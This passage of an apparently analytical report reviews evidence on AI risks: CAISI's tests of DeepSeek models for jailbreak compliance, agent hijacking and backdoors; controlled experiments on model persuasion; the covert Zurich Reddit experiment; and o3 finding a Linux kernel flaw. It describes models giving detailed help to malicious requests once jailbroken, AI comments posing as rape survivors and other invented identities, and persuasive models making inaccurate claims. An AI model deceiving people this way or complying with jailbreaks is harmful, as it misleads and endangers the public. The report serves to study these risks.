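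CAISI's jailbreak test was closer to the early tests of R1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST's summary does not give the number of requests here either, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Even with 30 requests, the Wilson intervals would be roughly 79% to 98% for R1-0528 and 3% to 26% for the US models.

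Ticong gives slightly different figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for US models, and describes the answers as detailed. These figures probably come from a different measure, since 94% falls outside the DeepSeek range.

### Less capable and less guarded

CAISI published the following scores in December 2025, when it added results for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CVE-Bench is the set of critical web software flaws from Kang's group. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, and GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

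| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 72.6% |

DeepSeek's best model was well behind GPT-5 at hacking. On Cybench, a test of 40 hacking tasks, its gaps with Opus 4 and gpt-oss were small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek's models were improving fast. V3.1 scored more than twice as high on the test as R1.

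In a later analysis of cheating by models, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. Removing the three cases would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points, leaving it far ahead.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best US models and had weaker safeguards. A criminal would get better help from GPT-5 but would usually have to get past its refusals first, while almost anyone who could copy a jailbreak could get DeepSeek's weaker help. Which model poses the greater risk depends on whether the criminal needs the extra ability, and a mediocre model may be enough for phishing emails.

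The comparison with gpt-oss suggests that DeepSeek's release added little to what skilled attackers could do by the autumn of 2025. They could remove either model's refusals, and gpt-oss did slightly better on both hacking tests.

### Biological and chemical weapons

None of the findings NIST published from the 2025 report concerns a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons. The closest is the GPQA score, which measures general scientific knowledge. The jailbreak result shows only how often the model complied.

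The report therefore neither supports nor undermines Amodei's claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons. DeepSeek's lag in hacking may not have extended to biology. Opus 4 was far ahead of V3.1 and R1-0528 on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, but scored slightly lower than both on GPQA, a science benchmark.

### Criticism of the 2025 report

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that these remarks show the report was industrial policy presented as science. He makes "uncensored" models, so he has an interest in defending open models that refuse few requests, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

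Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which he thought would have been just as easy to jailbreak. In Cisco's test, Llama was indeed almost as easy to jailbreak as R1. But CAISI included one open US model, gpt-oss, which Hartford called "hilariously easy to jailbreak". If the 8% figure is a plain average over all four US models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, far below R1-0528's 94%. NIST's summary does not give gpt-oss's own rate, which would be the fairest comparison.

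Hartford also objected, correctly, that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. This matters more when a government agency is comparing its own country's companies with a foreign rival. The usual defence of private benchmarks, including SecureBio's private questions, is that developers cannot train on them. CAISI relied on this argument in 2026, when it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse on tests that included private ones than on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report.

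The political framing is a reason to be cautious about CAISI's choice of questions. For example, CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives but reported no equivalent test for American narratives. The framing is a weaker reason to doubt the jailbreak result, because Cisco and other testers had already found R1 easy to jailbreak. CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

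An article in Just Security proposes reducing the problem by having the government set one standard for every model, American or foreign, covering jailbreaks, hijacking and backdoors. According to the article, no Chinese model so far would come close to passing.

### Downloaded weights, hosted services and app bans

Most usefully, Hartford distinguished three ways to use DeepSeek, each with different risks. People who use DeepSeek's app or developer interface send their data to servers in China. Those who download the weights keep the data on their own machines, and those who use a copy hosted by another company have to trust that company. Hartford accused NIST of blurring these cases by counting downloads while warning about national security.

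In its jailbreak comparison, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without the risk control system that DeepSeek runs on its official service, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can filter requests to their hosted models. Part of the gap between 94% and 8% may come from these filters rather than the models' training. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between a downloaded DeepSeek model and a paid US service, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek's app would have responded.

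CAISI addressed this point in its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, without mentioning its critics. It explained that it ran Chinese models without extra filters to match how they would work on a customer's own servers. It warned that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Restrictions on the DeepSeek app were mostly about data. The app collects chat histories and details of the user's device and stores them in China, where the government could demand access. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek because of national security concerns. Such bans are not evidence that the model can do anything dangerous, since an agency could have the same concerns about a foreign app that doesn't use AI.

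Running the model locally removes the risk of sending data to DeepSeek, as Hartford argued. He suggested that readers check this by monitoring their network traffic while the model runs. This check would not detect the weakness CAISI found, because hijacking requires an agent with access to something like email. A hijacked agent on a company's own server could still send login details to whoever wrote the malicious message.

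### Tests of V4

In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched US models released about two months earlier. CAISI found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI noted that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance.

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success is

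$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

That scale covers subjects from mathematics to hacking. To measure hacking alone, CAISI used a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. It estimated V4 Pro's score at 32% from a subset of the challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

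The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart gave the impression that the gap between US and Chinese models was widening, but the article pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. The eight-month estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not on whether the gap is widening.

The May evaluation did not report on safeguards. CAISI tested V4's safeguards in July, when it used the model as a comparison for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One test used a private set of sensitive biology questions. V4 and the other Chinese models tested answered these more often than GLM-5.2, which answered them much more often than the US models. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were accurate, so V4's biological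 capability remains unknown.

GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, chose the one that worked best against each model in each situation, and then measured how often it succeeded in new trials. None hijacked GLM-5.2. This makes Just Security's verdict on Chinese models look too sweeping, at least for hijacking, although US models held out longer against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model.

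Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. If they did the same to R1-0528's answers, the 94% figure from 2025 overstates how much useful help R1-0528 gave.

### Other governments and CAISI's silence

Other governments have published much less evidence about DeepSeek's models. The UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed comparison of an open-weight Chinese model with closed ones in 2026, but that model was GLM-5.2, which DeepSeek did not make. The Chinese-language tests of R1 and V3 took their categories of harm from a Chinese government standard, but they were not government tests. Ticong also mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei made with Zhejiang University. Huawei claims that it blocks nearly all common threats, but that claim is not independent evidence.

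CAISI is well placed to do more. By May 2026 it had completed over 40 evaluations under agreements with AI developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weakened or removed safeguards. It can test DeepSeek's open models without such an agreement. Its current mandate includes biological and chemical weapons as well as backdoors in foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is CAISI's new name.

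Backdoors remain a concern in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. NIST's summary of the 2025 report mentions no test for backdoors, and Hartford noted that the report contained no evidence of them.

Outsiders may not see the results of future tests. In June 2026, Hsiao relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The assessment of GLM-5.2 still appeared the following month. But by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting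 to the White House.

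## Controlled experiments on persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than hazardous biology because they can safely try to change participants' minds about topics such as school uniforms. Academics and the UK's AI Security Institute have run experiments in which released models argued with tens of thousands of paid participants. The models usually changed people's minds, often by more than human persuaders did. The danger is harder to judge because persuasion is a normal part of politics, charity and advertising. The harm depends on what the model argues for, whether its claims are true and how many people it reaches.

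### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to talk with a model that argues for the statement. The others form a control group, which has no conversation or chats with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end:

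$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{model}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 50. Afterwards, the people who talked with the persuasive model average 62 and the control group averages 52. The effect is 10 percentage points, not 12, because the control group's ratings rose by two points without persuasion.

A 10-point effect is an average, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 points and the rest not at all.

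To find out whether a change in opinion lasts, researchers survey the same people again weeks or months later. If a 10-point effect has shrunk to 4 points, 40% of it remains. The follow-up also needs a control group, since the news can change opinions too.

### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 900 people, who each debated GPT-4 or another participant online for ten minutes. Each person defended an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

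People rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and Salvi and colleagues reported the results as odds. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans without such data. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26.0% to 160.7%. An increase of 81.2% is an odds ratio of 1.812, which corresponds to a probability of

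$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 64.4\%$$

Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. The change in opinions was less dramatic than this sounds, with an average difference of 0.36 points on the five-point scale in a simpler analysis. In all the other conditions, people tended to move towards the side they were defending, so part of GPT-4's lead comes from people moving away from their human opponents' position.

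Without personal data, GPT-4's odds of persuading someone were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had published almost the same result for personalised GPT-4 in a March 2024 working paper based on 820 people, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*.

The human debaters may not have tried very hard, so *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The models were still more persuasive.

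### Conspiracy beliefs

The best-known result on persuasion is about correcting false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with the model about something else.

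The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The reduction is relative, so someone who began at 80 on the 100-point scale would fall to 64. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

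In 2026, *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. On 29 September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data covering 2,044 people with complete ratings. The corrected data still showed the reduction of about 20% and the two-month effect.

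Independent replication is better evidence than the researchers' own reanalysis. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments, according to *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies and later appeared in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 percentage points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

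The researchers varied several features of the models to see which affected persuasion. One was post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Another was the prompt, in which they told the model to use one of eight strategies.

| Change | Comparison | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
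| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | With a reward model against without | 2.32 |
| Post-training for persuasion, companies' own models | With a reward model against without | 0.63 |
| Prompt | Told to use facts and evidence against told only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal data | With against without | 0.43 |

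The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without much computing power could build a strong persuader without having to get past a company's safeguards.

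More persuasive models generally made more factual claims. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than facts and evidence.

But many of the added claims were wrong. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its accuracy rate was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. For the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and that almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

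The false claims were probably a by-product of saying more, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Voting preferences

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than the choice of a president. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested models during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election, knowing that it would try to persuade them.

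The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 percentage points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland. These figures are shifts on a preference scale, not the percentage of voters who switched. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

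One group of researchers estimated that chatbots had roughly four times the effect of adverts in the 2016 and 2020 US elections. But in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds were about equally persuasive on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned 5,267 people to the chatbot, the video or a placebo.

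Chen and colleagues compared chatbots and adverts more fairly, because they tested both at the same time on the same kind of people, whereas Lin and colleagues compared their conversations with adverts from earlier elections. Both results could still be right, since one concerns candidates and the other policies.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Earlier comparisons of models with human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that much of the variation came from differences in context between the studies. Few of the humans in the experiments described so far were skilled persuaders, so a model could beat them without being more persuasive than the people campaigns and charities hire.

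Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against stronger human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking with a human or an AI. In the three experiments on political attitudes, they told models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to persuade with information. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

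| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them used a tool in two four-hour sessions to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which was not statistically significant.

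The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human speed and length, factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This may also explain why GPT-4 without personal data had no clear lead over humans in Salvi and colleagues' debates. The researchers told the model to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. Liu and colleagues linked part of their models' advantage to "maximizers", words such as "completely" that express strong conviction. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still won.

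The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these averages. The exact ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is clear.

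The set-up did not suit the human experts, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, and who had to persuade strangers in writing. The researchers acknowledged that humans might do better in person or with people who already trust them. The results show that released models can beat skilled people at persuading strangers by text, which is how some campaigns and fraudsters work.

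### Does personal data help?

Fears about AI persuasion often concern personalisation, where a model uses what it knows about someone to choose its arguments. Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (p = 0.04). In September 2026, they corrected a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07, and accepted that this comparison cannot establish an advantage from personalisation (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2026, *Author Correction*). Their finding that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans still holds.

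In the corrected estimate, personal data raised the odds of agreement by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the benefit could be large or almost zero. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was far bigger and could detect small effects. It found that personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none of the methods tested added more than one point. After the correction, the two studies' results no longer really conflict.

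In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages had no clear advantage either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than written messages.

Matz and colleagues found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to give more money to politicians who used matching messages. But the experiment compared messages written for liberals with messages written for conservatives. A liberal may prefer the liberal message without finding it any better than a good general argument. Ratings also don't show whether a message changed people's minds.

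Personal data may add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in conversation, because the chatbot can respond to the objection someone has just typed, which is probably more useful than knowing the person's age or employment status. Salvi et al. and Hackenburg et al. gave their models survey answers, so they did not test what a chatbot could do with months of someone's private conversations.

### From paid surveys to real influence

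Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a paid online study. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on attitudes, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people outside a study would spend that long arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. Both Hackenburg teams accept that this could greatly limit AI's influence.

The number of people reached can matter more than the effect on each of them. If a campaign gets one voter in 100 to have a conversation that moves them by four points, the average shift across all voters is 0.04 points. An advert that is a quarter as effective but reaches half of all voters would shift the average by 0.5 points, more than 12 times as much.

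In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fixed payment, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, so people seem to have found them engaging. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to attract them, but its developer or someone else would have to make it argue for a side.

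Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their newer experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

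A shift of 1.9 points could matter in a very close election, but only if it changed votes and the campaign reached enough people. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but none of these experiments tested this. They also think the lasting effect makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. This is reasonable, but it applies only to the small part of the effect that lasted and doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 points was sincere.

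Evidence on whether AI can change entrenched views is mixed. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for personalised GPT-4 on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. But the debaters had picked those issues because they expected to argue them persuasively. The much smaller shifts among American voters are probably a better guide to partisan attitudes.

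These experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that models can persuade people than that this ability is dangerous. Researchers could learn more by testing persuasion where people normally argue, but an experiment on Reddit showed that this raises the problem of consent. The uncertainty about the danger also affects company policy, since OpenAI has changed how it tracks persuasion as a risk.

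### Persuading people of true and false things

The results on conspiracy theories show that the same ability can do good. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, later used AI conversations against antisemitic conspiracy theories. Another team that included Rand showed that a chatbot could also counter theories about very recent events, when few corrections were available, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. The team tested it on 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk.

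*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these conversations worked because truth is easier to argue for. Models argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The 3,996 participants were Americans, and the models had their standard safeguards but were allowed to lie. The models substantially raised average belief in a theory when they argued for it and substantially lowered it when they argued against it. Participants also rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory.

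The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for it, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Participants who heard the case against a theory also wrote much more accurate practice posts for social media, while hearing the case for it had little effect on participants' posts.

People are poor judges of whether a persuasive model is telling the truth. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

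Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found two protections that do not depend on the listener. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A propagandist would not include that instruction, so protection against deliberate misuse has to come from the developer. This protection is weakest for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals and even a small model can become a strong persuader, as the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B showed.

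## Observations in live settings

People in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part, and the agents in Kang's hacking experiments attacked copies of software that nobody was using. Researchers who observe models outside the laboratory can see how the models perform against real targets and what people do with them when nobody has set a task. But these researchers lose control over who takes part and what else affects the result, and in the best-known case they did not ask for consent.

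### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even in part, the poster awards it a "delta". An anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the experiment.

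The researchers began with 34 accounts, according to Ho in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still post but nobody else saw their posts. The other 13 carried on. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas in total.

For each new post, a model first checked that a reply would not need knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model had read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The first two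 conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

For each reply, a model judged 16 candidates in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winner, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
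| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personal data made no clear difference, which fits the laboratory results on personalisation.

### Invented identities

Many of the comments misrepresented who was writing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

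*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a job, an ethnicity or an experience. A language model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors in the 100 cases they checked. Only 3.9% of comments cited formal qualifications, while 64.7% appealed to direct personal experience, which other users cannot check. The archive does not record which model or condition produced each comment, so it cannot show whether the lies earned extra deltas.

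The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also falsely told the models, in the instructions for profiling users, that those users had given informed consent.

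### Why the comparison with human commenters is weak

According to the draft, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum. The human baseline includes all direct replies to posts, even hasty ones by people who did not much care about persuading anyone. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. People also chose which posts to answer, whereas the researchers filtered posts and then randomly assigned them to the AI conditions.

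The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing the AI with people who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised AI had a higher success rate than 99% of them, and than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. These experts presumably did try to persuade, which makes them the better comparison, although they too chose which posts to answer.

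Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that were later deleted and based their results on the remaining 478. Suppose that the three conditions were about equal in size. The AI would then have earned about 70 deltas on those 478 posts. If it earned none on the discarded posts, its success rate over all 1,061 would be about 6.6%, less than half the rate in the two best conditions but still more than twice the human rate. The draft does not explain whether the human baseline excludes deleted posts too. (The 137 deltas for 1,783 comments work out at 7.7%, but that total apparently includes comments outside the main analysis.)

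The false identities also make the result hard to interpret. Some of the AI's advantage over honest commenters may have come from posing as, for example, a rape survivor when it suited the argument, which any dishonest person could also do.

A delta is also an imprecise measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of older discussions on the forum, distinguishes between full reversals of opinion, modified views, and concessions that the other side has a point. The Zurich researchers counted every delta equally and did not check whether the changes lasted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the Zurich study had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the accounts being persuaded may have been AI.

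I would be surprised if none of the advantage were real, a sceptic might say, but how large it was is anyone's guess.

The 6.6% figure suggests that the AI beat the typical commenter, even under the worst assumption about the discarded posts. The estimate that it did three to six times as well is much less certain.

The researchers also reported that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. The forum's rules limit such accusations, which makes this weaker evidence that users failed to notice. When the moderators announced the experiment, they clarified that users could discuss the fake accounts without breaking Rule 3. Reddit, however, had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, a spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

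### How the moderators found out, and why the results stayed unpublished

The researchers first told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told the forum's users on 26 April. In their announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), they said they would have refused permission. They also accused the researchers of switching from arguments based on values to personalised ones without asking the ethics committee again.

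That committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI.

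The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But it told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that it could not forbid publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit also promised to do more to verify that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

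The researchers then decided not to publish. They apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The draft still circulates because Retraction Watch kept a copy. It has not been peer-reviewed, and outsiders cannot recalculate its success rates.

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent cannot show what a malicious campaign would achieve. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without deceiving anyone. OpenAI's method is clearly more ethical, but it does not measure how users respond in a live argument. But the need for secrecy does not explain why the accounts posed as abuse survivors. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to a lasting harm in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws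 fire for ethics concerns*, asking whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots.

### A new flaw in the Linux kernel

Security researcher Sean Heelan was looking for flaws in public code, so consent was not an issue. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 found a flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan used the model through its ordinary developer interface, with no tools or agent software. Nobody had reported the flaw before, so it was a zero-day in the usual sense, unlike the flaws in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

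Heelan first benchmarked o3 on another ksmbd flaw, which he had already found by hand, by giving it the relevant code. Out of 100 runs, o3 found the flaw in 8, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (His counts add up to 102.) The 95% interval for a rate of 8 in 100 is about 4% to 15%.

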